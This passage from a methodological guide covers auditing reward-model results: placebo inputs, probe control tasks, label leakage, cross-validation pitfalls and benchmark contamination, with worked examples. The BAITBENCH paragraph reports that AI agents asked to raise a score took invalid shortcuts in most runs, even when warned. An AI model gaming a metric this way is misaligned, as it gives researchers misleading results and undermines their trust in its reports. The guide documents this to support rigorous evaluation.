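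Both versions of the reward model, with and without the added features, should be trained in the same code. A bug that slows down both distorts the comparison less than one that slows down only the baseline.

### Placebo inputs

Even with a well-tuned baseline, a gain can have several explanations, including extra layers, regularisation and chance. Placebos separate these explanations by keeping some properties of the added input and destroying others. Each version of the experiment is called an arm, as in a medical trial.

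| Arm | What stays | What goes | If it does as well as the real input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant input | Extra layers and sequence length | All variation in the values | The gain comes from the architecture or the training procedure |
| Matched noise | Also the typical size and spread of the values | Any connection with the text, and patterns among the values | Variation helps, probably as regularisation, but content doesn't |
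| Real features from another example | Also realistic patterns among the values | The connection with this particular answer | Plausible values are enough |
| Features shuffled within the answer | The answer's own values, with their total and average | Which value belongs to which word | The model uses only answer-level totals |
| Added input alone | The real values in the right order | The text | The text contributes nothing, which suggests leakage |

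A constant input is the simplest placebo, but it doesn't match capacity perfectly. A constant passed through a linear layer only adds the same offset everywhere, so most of the extra weights are redundant. If the constant is zero, those weights don't train at all, so the feature's training-set average is a better choice. If the constant is repeated for each word, the number of repeats still reveals the answer's length, though the model can already get that from the text.

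Placebo noise needs to resemble the real feature values. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a typical design for recordings of the brain's magnetic field, which draws random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the training data. This would match reading times poorly, because they are never negative and include many exact zeros for words that readers skip. Drawing each number at random from the real reading times solves both problems.

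Auditors can draw the noise once or redraw it on every pass over the data. Fixed noise lets the model identify and memorise individual pairs, and redrawing it makes this harder. A predicted reading time doesn't change between passes, so fixed noise matches it more closely, but redrawn noise is the better test of regularisation.

A placebo that swaps features between examples must ignore the labels. If features always move from one chosen answer to another chosen answer, they can carry a faint trace of the label that the text does not contain, and the placebo may then beat the real input. A careful auditor also swaps separately within the training set and the test set, and only between answers of similar length. If the lengths differ, the program has to cut or pad the features, and the model may learn to recognise those changes.

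Shuffling predicted reading times within an answer keeps their total the same but changes which words they belong to. For example, if four words have predicted times of 180, 0, 240 and 212 milliseconds, the total is still 632 after the shuffle, but the zero may now belong to a rare technical term. If accuracy stays the same, the model was using something like total reading time, which mostly reflects length. The natural follow-up is a baseline that uses only length.

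With small changes, these arms also work for other inputs. For critiques, the constant could be one generic critique for every answer, the noise could be random words, and the swap could use a critique of an answer to a different prompt. For user profiles, each user gets someone else's profile. Shuffling within an answer doesn't apply to an input that is a single value.

An added input that scores 50% when used alone may still be useful, because some inputs, such as a user's age, can help only in combination with the text. A score well above 50% means that the input predicts the label on its own. This may be harmless for a derived input, which summarizes the text, but it is a reason to look for leakage if the input is the recorded gaze of the annotator who chose the label.

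A test input that should improve accuracy is also useful. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026), on decoding text from brain signals, compares random keywords, keywords decoded from the signal, and the correct keywords. A reward-model audit could add a number that points to the chosen answer in 65% of the pairs that are difficult for the baseline. If accuracy on those pairs doesn't rise, the model has trouble using added inputs at all, so a failure of the real features is weak evidence about their content.

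### A worked example

In an invented example, a paper reports 64% accuracy for its text-only baseline and 70% with eye-movement features. An auditor retunes the baseline, then trains two models with placebo inputs, giving all three the same budget as the eye-movement model.

| Run | Accuracy | Change | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text-only baseline | 64.0% | – | – |
| Retuned text-only baseline | 68.0% | +4.0 | Equal tuning |
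| Matched noise | 68.5% | +0.5 | Extra layers and random variation |
| Features from another answer | 69.0% | +0.5 | Realistic values |
| Real features | 70.0% | +1.0 | Features that belong to the answer |

Of the reported 6-point gain, 4 points come from tuning, and 1 more appears even when the added features are unrelated to the answer. That leaves about 1 point that comes from the content of the features. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, 1 point is a net difference of 20 pairs, so the auditor would need error bars before treating it as real.

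The content would account for 2 points of the gain if both placebos had scored 68%, the same as the retuned baseline, and for none of it if noise had reached 70%.

Suppose instead that the swapped features had scored 66%, below the retuned baseline. The gain to report would then be 2 points, the real features' improvement over that baseline, which is the best available model without them. The 4-point gap between the real and swapped features would overstate the value of the content, because features from the wrong answer can mislead a model, and here they would have lowered accuracy by 2 points.

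### Placebos in training and at test time

In the worked example, each placebo arm was a new model, trained and tested on the placebo. Replacing the finished model's added input only at test time takes less compute, but it measures how much the model depends on the input, not how much the input improved it. The dependence can be far larger than the improvement, because a model may come to rely on a feature for things it could have learned from the text.

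Performance may also drop because the replacement input is unfamiliar. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, warns that arbitrary noise can be unlike anything in the model's training data, so a drop in performance is weak evidence that the real signal mattered. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes a test-time swap for reward models that pairs each solution with a different question. This is a good test of whether a trained model uses the question, but it can't show how well a model trained without the right questions would perform.

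Test-time placebos are most useful when replacing the real features with noise barely changes the model's scores. This result means the model is not using the features, so whatever raised its accuracy must have happened during training. The auditor should compare the scores themselves, since accuracy can stay level while many individual predictions change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

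Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game, and also to predict what they would observe next. Success rates were 68.6% with the correct observations as targets and averaged 78.8% with meaningless placebos, such as shuffled observations or random words. A second random seed gave 57.9% and 67.9%. An arm with the same amount of computation but no target reached 48.6%, so the extra training step helped, probably as a regulariser, but the content of the targets didn't. The study used only two seeds and tested training targets rather than inputs. Still, a researcher who had compared only the correct targets with no targets would have found a 20-point gain and credited it to the content.

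Random rewards are another example. Chandak and colleagues discuss a paper in which reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 28.8 points on a set of 500 problems, while random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Random rewards often failed with other model families, so the result seems to depend on what this model had already learned. Chandak and colleagues also questioned this paper's baseline, as one of the seven they disputed. A low baseline inflates both gains equally, so the 7.4-point difference between them is more trustworthy than either gain.

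### The noise test in EEG-to-text decoding

The best-known case of a placebo overturning a line of results comes from research on turning brain activity into text. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups had trained models to use EEG recordings to reconstruct the sentence a person was reading, with apparently good results.

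In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) retrained a leading system on real EEG and on random numbers, then tested both versions on both kinds of input. They also varied the language model that writes the text, using BART, T5 and one other. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct previous words at every step. Without it, the model receives its own previous words instead, as it would in real use. The last column uses a different mix of reading tasks.

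| Trained on | Tested on | BART, teacher forcing | BART, without | T5, without | T5, without, second mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 | 16.64 | 16.76 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 | 15.42 | 15.70 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 | 15.95 | 15.86 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 | 15.54 | 16.26 |

BART did slightly better when it had never received any EEG. The scores in the third column are high because of teacher forcing, which always gives the language model the correct words so far, letting it guess many of the next ones. Without teacher forcing, the output had little to do with the text. For example, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for a sentence from a film review.

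The T5 results are less clear, and they show why the two kinds of placebo should be kept separate. In the second mix, replacing EEG with noise at test time lowered the score by 1.06 points. A T5 model trained and tested on noise scored 0.50 points below the EEG version, so about half of the apparent effect came from giving a model an input it had not trained on. The remaining half-point might be a real signal, but there are no error bars to judge it by.

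The field has since changed its methods, though not completely. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that several systems still rely on teacher forcing in evaluation, because without it their output is too poor to assess. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GLIM, a newer system that works without teacher forcing, and found that it still wrote fluent sentences from pure noise. Their own system produces disordered words when given noise, which they take as a sign that it depends on the brain signal. They may well be right, but they replaced the signal only at test time, so the result doesn't show how much the signal improves the text.

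*EEGHyena2* (2026) compares its decoder with Llama-2, a language model given the same opening words and length limit but no EEG. The decoder scored 1.58 points higher on a measure that rewards words in the right order. Llama-2 did better on several other measures and recovered slightly more of the meaningful words that followed the opening, though no method recovered more than 3% of them.

A noise test can also support a claim. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* cites a system that reconstructs the meaning of language from brain scans using a strong language model. When its developers replaced the scan-based scores with random ones, decoding fell to chance. Here too they made the replacement after training, but they kept the language model, which could not decode above chance without the scan-based scores.

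### Control tasks for probes

Another kind of control leaves the input unchanged and randomises the labels. It comes from research with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal states. High probe accuracy might mean that the language model represents parts of speech, or that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself.

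*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separated these possibilities by giving every distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which tag goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
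|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network's high accuracy is little evidence about the language model, because the network does almost as well on random labels. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse a ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

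Control tasks became a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents them as one. A known weakness is that the score on random labels doesn't necessarily measure only the probe's capacity, because the representation can make memorising easier or harder. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built by prompting a pretrained language model reached 74.5% on the random tags. That made it the least selective probe in the study by this measure, although another test had suggested the opposite. A similar caution applies to reward models. An auditor can randomise the labels of the training pairs and compare how quickly the models with and without the added input memorise them. This shows whether the input makes memorising easier, but it can't replace the placebo arms.

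A shuffle is most informative when it preserves exactly what a rival explanation relies on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which of a model's internal states, taken from different points in its reasoning, will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate intact. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average lead in AUC of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for the other.

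To test whether length explains the gain, an auditor can create a placebo by swapping the added features only between answers of equal length. To test topic, the auditor swaps them only between answers on the same topic. If the real features still yield higher accuracy than the placebo, the difference must come from something other than the matched property.

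## Leakage through the added input

An added input that leaks the label will outperform every placebo, because random noise and swapped features destroy the leak along with any legitimate content. Suppose the features include the last position of the annotator's mouse, which is on the button for the preferred answer. Accuracy would be near 100% with the real features and about the same as the text-only baseline with the placebos. The comparison would correctly show that the content of the input matters, but a reward model would never have that content when scoring new answers.

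A leak in the added input also directly inflates the reported gain, because it helps only the model that receives that input. If test answers end up in the training text, the baseline can benefit too.

### A taxonomy of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. A later version of the list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The table gives examples of these types for reward models.

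| Type | Example with an added input |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers report accuracy on the training pairs |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | They rescale gaze features using the average over all pairs |
| Selecting features on training and test data | They keep the features that best predict the labels of all pairs |
| Duplicates | The same pair is in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | The writer of a critique knew the label |
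| Temporal leakage | A user profile draws on choices the user made later |
| Dependence between training and test samples | The same user or prompt is in both sets |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Researchers drop the pairs on which annotators hesitated |

Illegitimate features are the most relevant kind of leakage here, because any added input could be one. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, using inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised the study for leakage in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, although the study's researchers had tested the model on unseen data from the following year. Separating training from test data can't fix this kind of leakage, because the feature reveals the answer in both sets.

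Leakage can also explain most of a method's apparent advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil war and found errors in four, the only four that reported complex models beating logistic regression. One of the four used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three of the papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the other.

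### Signals recorded after the choice

Diagnostic codes are a clear medical example of an input that becomes available too late. Hospitals finalise these codes after a patient leaves, yet *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* found studies that used them to predict events during the same stay. Some codes, such as the one for brain death, are almost equivalent to the outcome when the model is predicting death in hospital.

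The equivalent in gaze and mouse data is anything recorded after the annotator has chosen an answer. That moment is hard to identify because people usually decide before they click. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and Bai (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, recorded the gaze of 30 people comparing AI-generated images in 1,800 trials. Gaze shifted toward the chosen image about one second before the decision, and a model using gaze features predicted the choice with 68% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from people looking at an image they have already chosen.

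An auditor can test for this by rebuilding the features from recordings that end at the click, then one, two and five seconds before it, and retraining the model each time. Suppose accuracy is 68% with the full recording, 61% without the last second and 60% without the last five, while text alone gives 59%. Most of the gain then comes from the act of choosing. A gradual decline would be more consistent with a preference that forms during reading. Shorter recordings also contain less data, so the auditor can compare these results with those from recordings that have the same number of seconds cut from random earlier points.

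Researchers also need to remove the final seconds of a session before calculating features that summarise the whole session, such as average gaze position or total reading time.

### Critiques written with the label

A language model that is shown which answer won can write a persuasive critique of the loser. A reward model given that critique can then pick the winner just by detecting which answer the critique favours. *RORA* (2024), a paper on evaluating written explanations, notes that a bad explanation can score very highly on a standard measure of usefulness by restating the label.

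*REV* (2022) describes a measure that partly corrects for this, called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). A small model first tries to predict the label from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the example counts as leaking. The next step is to calculate how much the explanation raises accuracy over the text alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking examples, and average the two gains with equal weight:

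$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(G_{\text{leaking}}+G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 800 of 1,000 critiques leak. Adding the critique raises accuracy from 65% to 95% on those pairs and from 65% to 66% on the other 200. The ordinary average gain is 24.2 points, while LAS is 15.5. An auditor should report the two gains separately, since even LAS doesn't show how little the critiques help when they don't leak. RORA points out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks.

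Preference pairs have only two possible labels, so the small model will guess correctly about half the time even from a useless critique. Many harmless critiques will therefore count as leaking. The non-leaking group will contain only critiques that led the small model to the wrong answer, which biases that group against the added input.

A more direct test is to have the same model write new critiques without the label. If accuracy falls from 85% to 70% when the new critiques replace the old ones, and the baseline is 68%, then 15 of the 17 points came from the label. The auditor should also retrain the reward model on the new critiques, so that it doesn't rely on them as heavily as it did on the old ones. The auditor can also give the critic the wrong label on purpose. If the reward model's choices switch along with the critiques, they depend on the label the critic received.

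Labels can still legitimately be used in training. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a judge with human critiques, but on held-out pairs the judge writes its own critique before choosing an answer. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) lets a teacher model use later outcomes, such as citation counts, to improve the instructions for a student model that evaluates research proposals. A separate auditor model rejects any instruction that reveals an outcome or preference label, mentions a held-out item, needs information that didn't exist at the proposal stage, or is so specific that it identifies a single proposal. The same checks would suit rubrics and user summaries in reward modelling.

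Ratings can leak the label in a similar way. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) examines autism screening models whose inputs included the questionnaire answers that determined the label. If a preference dataset labels the answer with the higher average rating as "chosen", the individual ratings determine the label, so they can't also be inputs.

### Reference answers that resemble the chosen answer

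Reference answers can help a great deal. In *S2J* (2025), giving language models the correct solution raised their accuracy at picking the better of two answers to around 95%. Without it, the models chose wrongly on 14.9 to 35.2% of the problems they could solve themselves, so a reference can help even when a model can solve the problem.

Whether adding a reference answer to the input causes leakage depends on where the reference came from. An official answer key to a mathematics problem exists independently of the two answers being compared. But some datasets treat a human-written answer as the chosen one and a model's answer as the rejected one. If the reference is that same human answer, or a paraphrase of it, the reward model can find the chosen answer by matching text.

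The simplest test is a program that picks whichever answer shares more words with the reference. If the program gets 84% and the reward model with the reference gets 86%, the reward model has learned little beyond matching. A high score from the program doesn't prove leakage, because correct answers to the same question often resemble one another. To find out whether there is leakage, the auditor can ask someone who has seen neither answer to write a new reference. If the new reference is as good as the old one, any accuracy lost by switching to it depended on the old one's resemblance to the chosen answer.

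### Annotator and source-model identity

In many datasets, the name of the language model that wrote an answer strongly predicts whether that answer is preferred, since some models usually beat others. If answers from model A win 75% of their comparisons with answers from model B, and every pair contains one of each, a reward model that receives only the names gets 75% accuracy. During RLHF, though, every answer comes from the language model being trained, so the name is always the same and can't help rank the answers.

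A reward model given source names can also score higher by learning a bias in the labels. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that LLM judges favour answers from related student models, such as those trained on data the judge generated. If such a judge supplied the labels, the reward model can use the names to predict the judge's favouritism.

Even after names are removed, other fields can reveal them. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes patient numbers that hospitals assign in order, one source after another. If most of the sick patients come from one source, the number predicts the illness. In preference data, file names, timestamps and answer IDs can likewise predict which answer is preferred. An auditor can train a small model on these fields alone, which should score about 50% if they leak nothing. The auditor can then measure the gain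 from the added input on pairs in which both answers come from the same source, and can also test on answers from a model that contributed nothing to the training data.

An annotator's identity, like a user's age, can help only in combination with features of the answers. Using identity this way is legitimate if the system will later serve the same people. For new users, the model has no past choices to link to their identity.

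### Feature generators trained on test items

The argument that a derived input adds no information fails if the input's generator has learned from the test labels. For example, if developers fine-tune a critic on an entire preference dataset before splitting the dataset into training and test sets for the reward model, the critic's critiques of the test pairs may reproduce labels it memorised, even though its prompt contains only the text.

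To check for leakage, auditors need the training data of the reward model and of every model that produces features for it. The fix is to split the data before training the feature-producing models, and to train them only on the training portion.

If the generator has memorised the training labels, its features will look more reliable in training than they are at test time, so the reward model will rely on them too much and may do worse than the baseline. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the training pairs into five parts and producing the features for each part with a generator trained on the other four. For the test pairs, they use a generator trained on all five.

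### Shared users, prompts and conversations

A random split of preference pairs can leave closely related pairs on both sides. Suppose researchers collect four answers to each prompt and compare every answer with every other, which yields six pairs. If each pair has an 80% chance of going into the training set, the chance that a given test pair has at least one related pair in training is

$$1-0.2^5=99.97\%$$

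If the training set shows that answer A beat B and that B beat C, a model can predict that A beats C without evaluating either answer.

*BAITBENCH* gives a simple model of what an added identifier can do in such a split. In this set of artificial prediction tasks by Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), one task has several samples from each source, such as a user or a device. The target for a sample from source $e$ is

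$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is a list of ordinary features, and $b_e$ is an offset unique to the source that can't be inferred from those features. A model that receives the source's identifier can estimate the offset by averaging that source's training targets. This improves its predictions for sources in the training data but not for new ones. In preference data, the offset could be one user's preference for short answers, and a detailed profile or a distinctive mouse pattern could identify that user.

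The tasks test whether AI agents take such shortcuts when told to improve a score. Across seven agents, the judges found shortcuts in 82.5% of runs on this task. Warning the agents against invalid methods lowered the rate across all tasks by only about 6 percentage points. Researchers who leave their experiments to agents should check the splits themselves.

A grouped split prevents this leakage by keeping all pairs from the same group in either the training set or the test set. Spangher and colleagues split their preference data by context, such as the prompt or question. The right grouping depends on the paper's claim. Kapoor and Narayanan allow the two sets to share groups when the claim is about data with the same dependence. If a paper claims to predict the future choices of existing users, those users belong in both sets, but the test choices should come later and involve different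 prompts. If the claim covers new users, each user should appear in only one set.

A claim about new users and new prompts requires test pairs in which neither the user nor the prompt appeared in training. If researchers reserve 20% of users and 20% of prompts for testing, and users and prompts mix evenly, only 4% of the pairs have both a reserved user and a reserved prompt. Another 64% have neither and can go into training. The other 32% have to stay out of both sets. Excluding that much data is a problem when the dataset is small, so researchers might instead report one test with new users and another with new prompts, and limit their claims accordingly.

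### Choosing features before cross-validation

Small datasets often lack enough pairs for a separate test set, so researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into equal parts, called folds, train on all but one, and test on the remaining one. They repeat this until they have tested on every fold, then average the results.

Cross-validation can underestimate error if researchers first choose features using all the data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give a textbook example with 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 predictors made of random noise. They keep the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the class labels across all the samples, then cross-validate a classifier that gives each sample the class of its nearest neighbour. The estimated error averages 3% over 50 simulations, but the true error is 50%.

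With 50 samples, the correlation between a noise predictor and the labels has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{50}=0.14$. About 2% of such predictors, or 100 out of 5,000, will have a correlation above 0.33 or below −0.33 by chance. The selected predictors fit the labels of all 50 samples, including those that later serve as test data. Retraining the classifier in each fold doesn't undo this, because the test labels were already used to choose its inputs.

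Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* have a version of this example with 200 people that selects the 20 most significant of 1,000 noise "genes". They also give an error of 3%, which seems too low. Each selected gene would have a correlation of only about 0.19 with the label, and a rough calculation puts the error nearer 20%. That is still far below the 50% expected by chance, but the effect shrinks with more samples and fewer candidate features.

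The same mistake has affected real studies. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a 2002 reanalysis by Ambroise and McLachlan of datasets with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 predictors. Cross-validation after feature selection gave error rates close to zero. The error rates were 15 to 20 points higher when the test samples were also held out from feature selection. In one case, the flawed procedure reached zero error even after the researchers scrambled the labels.

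Reward-model research can make this mistake too, as when Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, chose their top 50 features on all the data before cross-validating. The correct procedure puts the selection inside the loop:

1. Divide the pairs into ten folds, keeping related pairs together.
2. Set one fold aside and don't use its labels for anything yet.
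3. On the other nine folds, rank the features, decide how many to keep and tune the model's settings. Use a second, inner cross-validation within these nine folds to compare the options.
4. Train the model on all nine folds with the chosen features and settings.
5. Test it once on the fold set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other folds and average the ten results.

In the Stanford simulation, selecting the genes inside each fold brought the estimated error back to about 50%. The selected features may differ between folds, which is normal. The average accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the selection, rather than one fixed list of features.

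An auditor can check a finished pipeline by shuffling the labels and running everything again, starting with feature selection. Over several shuffles, pairwise accuracy should average about 50%. If it averages 58%, the pipeline is leaking. This check won't detect leakage from a critique whose writer had seen the original label, though, because shuffling breaks the link between the critique and the label.

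### The deployment test

One question covers most of these routes: would this input exist, in this form, when the reward model must score a new answer?

An input can be available in both evaluation and deployment but contain different information in each. For example, a returning user may have a profile in deployment, but it can't summarise all of their choices including the one being predicted, as a profile in the test data might. Similarly, a critic can comment on any new answer, but only without access to the human preference label.

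| Added input | Scoring new answers during RLHF | Labelling logged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reading times | Available | Available |
| Gaze before the choice | Only if a person reads every answer | Available if the logs include gaze |
| Mouse movement toward the vote button | Unavailable | Unavailable in sessions without a vote |
| Critique written without the label | Available | Available |
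| Critique written with the label | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Official answer key | Only for questions that have one | Only for questions that have one |
| Name of the source model | Available, but the same for every answer | Available if the logs include it |
| Profile from earlier choices | Only for known users | Only for users with a history |

The last column covers a legitimate exception. A company may have logs of many conversations in which people read two answers but never said which they preferred. A model that infers their preferences from recorded behaviour can label those conversations, and the company can then train a text-only reward model on the labels. New answers don't need recorded behaviour, since only the labelling model uses it.

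Medical researchers make a similar distinction. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) accepts that models using laboratory values that help define kidney disease can be useful for classifying current patients, but does not accept their high accuracy as evidence that they can predict the disease early.

The exception changes which signals are legitimate, but some still aren't. For example, a labelling model that relies on the mouse's path to the vote button will have nothing to use in a session without a vote. A fair test would record people as they read normally, ask for their preference only afterwards, and give the model only what was recorded before the question. The final reward model's accuracy can also differ from that of the labels, so the company has to measure it separately by training the text-only model on the inferred labels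 and testing it on new pairs without the recordings.

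## Test data in the training set

Leakage can also occur through contamination, when the ordinary training text contains items from the benchmark. If a reward model has trained on test prompts, answers or labels, part of its score comes from memorization. The text-only baseline can benefit too, so an auditor has to assess how contamination affects the gain separately from how it affects the absolute scores.

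The harm depends on which part of a test item got into the training data. A reward model learns little about which benchmark answer is better from a test prompt paired with different answers, but it can learn the labeled preference directly if the prompt appears with both benchmark answers and the label.

### How test items enter preference data

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes three ways test data can enter a training set: web pages that quote test questions, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include evaluation splits. Test data can also enter preference data through language models, which generate much of it. A model asked to write new prompts may instead reproduce ones it memorised in training. The benchmark and the training set can also draw on the same older dataset. For instance, some RewardBench prompts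 come from Alpaca, an instruction dataset that many developers train on.

Teams then pool these datasets. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2 from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them contain machine-written text. Nobody can check a collection of that size by hand, so developers search it with programs.

### N-gram overlap

The standard search looks for n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words.

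1. Put all text in lower case, strip the punctuation and split it into words.
2. List every run of $n$ words in the benchmark prompts and store the runs in an index.
3. Slide a window of $n$ words along each training prompt, one word at a time, and look up each run in the index.
4. Remove the training pair if it shares enough runs with a benchmark prompt. Often one is enough.

The 13-word question "Which planet in our solar system has the largest number of known moons" contains seven 7-grams and one 13-gram. A training prompt that begins "Tell me which planet in our solar system has the largest number of moons" shares an 11-word run with it, and therefore five 7-grams but no 13-gram, so a 7-gram filter removes the prompt but a 13-gram filter doesn't. Neither filter removes a paraphrase such as "What planet has the most moons that astronomers know about?"

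A larger $n$ produces fewer spurious matches but misses more edited copies. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, uses 13-token windows to reduce spurious matches, so a prompt with fewer than 13 tokens can never match. Shorter windows match stock phrases, so *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) acts on an n-gram match only if the two prompts also share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named entity. This rule and a search for exact matches led to the removal of 27 of 12,999 training prompts.

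Paraphrase is a problem at every value of $n$. The developers of K2-Horizon acknowledge that their search won't find a reworded or translated test item. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question also breaks every run that spans two options. The question itself may still match, unless it is generic, like "which of these is true", and all the content is in the options. Many filters also search only the first prompt in a conversation, so they miss benchmark answers that appear under a different prompt.

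### Embedding search and collection dates

An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Comparing these lists can reveal a paraphrase that shares no long run of words with the original. It also turns up many questions that are only about the same subject, so a second check has to separate these from the paraphrases.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind. It cuts training prompts and test questions into overlapping 512-byte pieces, compares them, and keeps the closest candidates for each test question. If the best similarity is at least 0.75 (1 is identical), or the training prompt contains at least half of the question's n-grams, a language model rates how serious the overlap is. *IronLLM* (2026) uses a similar search but defines contamination more narrowly, counting a training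 item only if it has the same meaning as the test item and tests the same thing. Its developers found only small score differences on most benchmarks after decontamination.

An auditor can use dates to check for test data without seeing the training text. Pairs collected in March 2025 can't contain a benchmark written that June, but they can contain older questions that the benchmark reuses. For example, JudgeBench takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, an existing public test, so a model could have trained on those questions before JudgeBench's answer pairs existed. The auditor needs the dates of the preference data, the base model, and any language model that wrote prompts or answers.

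### The overlap between Skywork-Reward and RewardBench

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) released about 82,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on them. The larger model took first place on RewardBench. While the team was writing the paper, the RewardBench maintainers reported that about 5,000 of the training prompts seemed to overlap with the benchmark.

Most of the test prompts found in the training set came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset generated with Llama 3.1 405B. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation and lets it write both the user's message and the answer. Lambert's note *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* suggests that Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, though the origin of each one remained unclear.

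The note includes the search script. It flags a training pair if the first prompt shares a single run of 7 to 13 words with any RewardBench prompt, and it scores each match by the number of shared runs of all seven lengths. For an unbroken match of $m$ words, where $m$ is at least 12 and no run repeats, the score is

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(m-n+1)=7m-63$$

The three matches that Lambert gives as examples score 2,128, 350 and 294. These scores fit unbroken runs of 313, 59 and 51 shared words, so the matches are copies rather than coincidences. But a prompt that shares only one seven-word phrase scores 1 and counts just as much in the totals.

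| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, original (v0.1) | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned (v0.2) | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

The two number columns count different things. Cleaning removed 4,957 training prompts, or 92% of those flagged, but 68% of the matched benchmark prompts still had a match in the data because the team cleaned only Magpie Ultra and left scattered matches in the other sources. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) calls the v0.2 model's benchmark score decontaminated, which is too strong.

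The 673 in the first column may be more than the number of distinct benchmark prompts, because the script works through one training source at a time and appears to count a prompt again for each source that matches it. If it does, the drop from 673 to 460 means that Magpie Ultra matched 213 benchmark prompts, with an average of 23 flagged training prompts for each. Some of those could be repeated copies, but an average that high suggests many shared stock phrases. Of the 673 matches, 530 are in mathematics or code. The code matches are spread almost evenly over six programming languages, probably because RewardBench repeats the same problems in each.

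### Why the cleaned models scored higher

The team retrained both models on the cleaned data with the same hyperparameters, and both scored slightly higher on RewardBench.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 92.5 | 93.1 | −1.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| 27B | 93.8 | 94.3 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

Liu and colleagues doubted for this reason that the overlap was real contamination, since contamination should have raised the original scores. They suggested that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's. Removing every remaining match as well gave almost the same results.

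The rise is good evidence that these prompts had not given the models a large advantage. That makes sense, because the script measured overlap in the prompts. Llama generated the answers to the Magpie prompts, and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the preferred ones. A reward model could memorise these prompts, answers and preferences without learning which RewardBench answer was correct.

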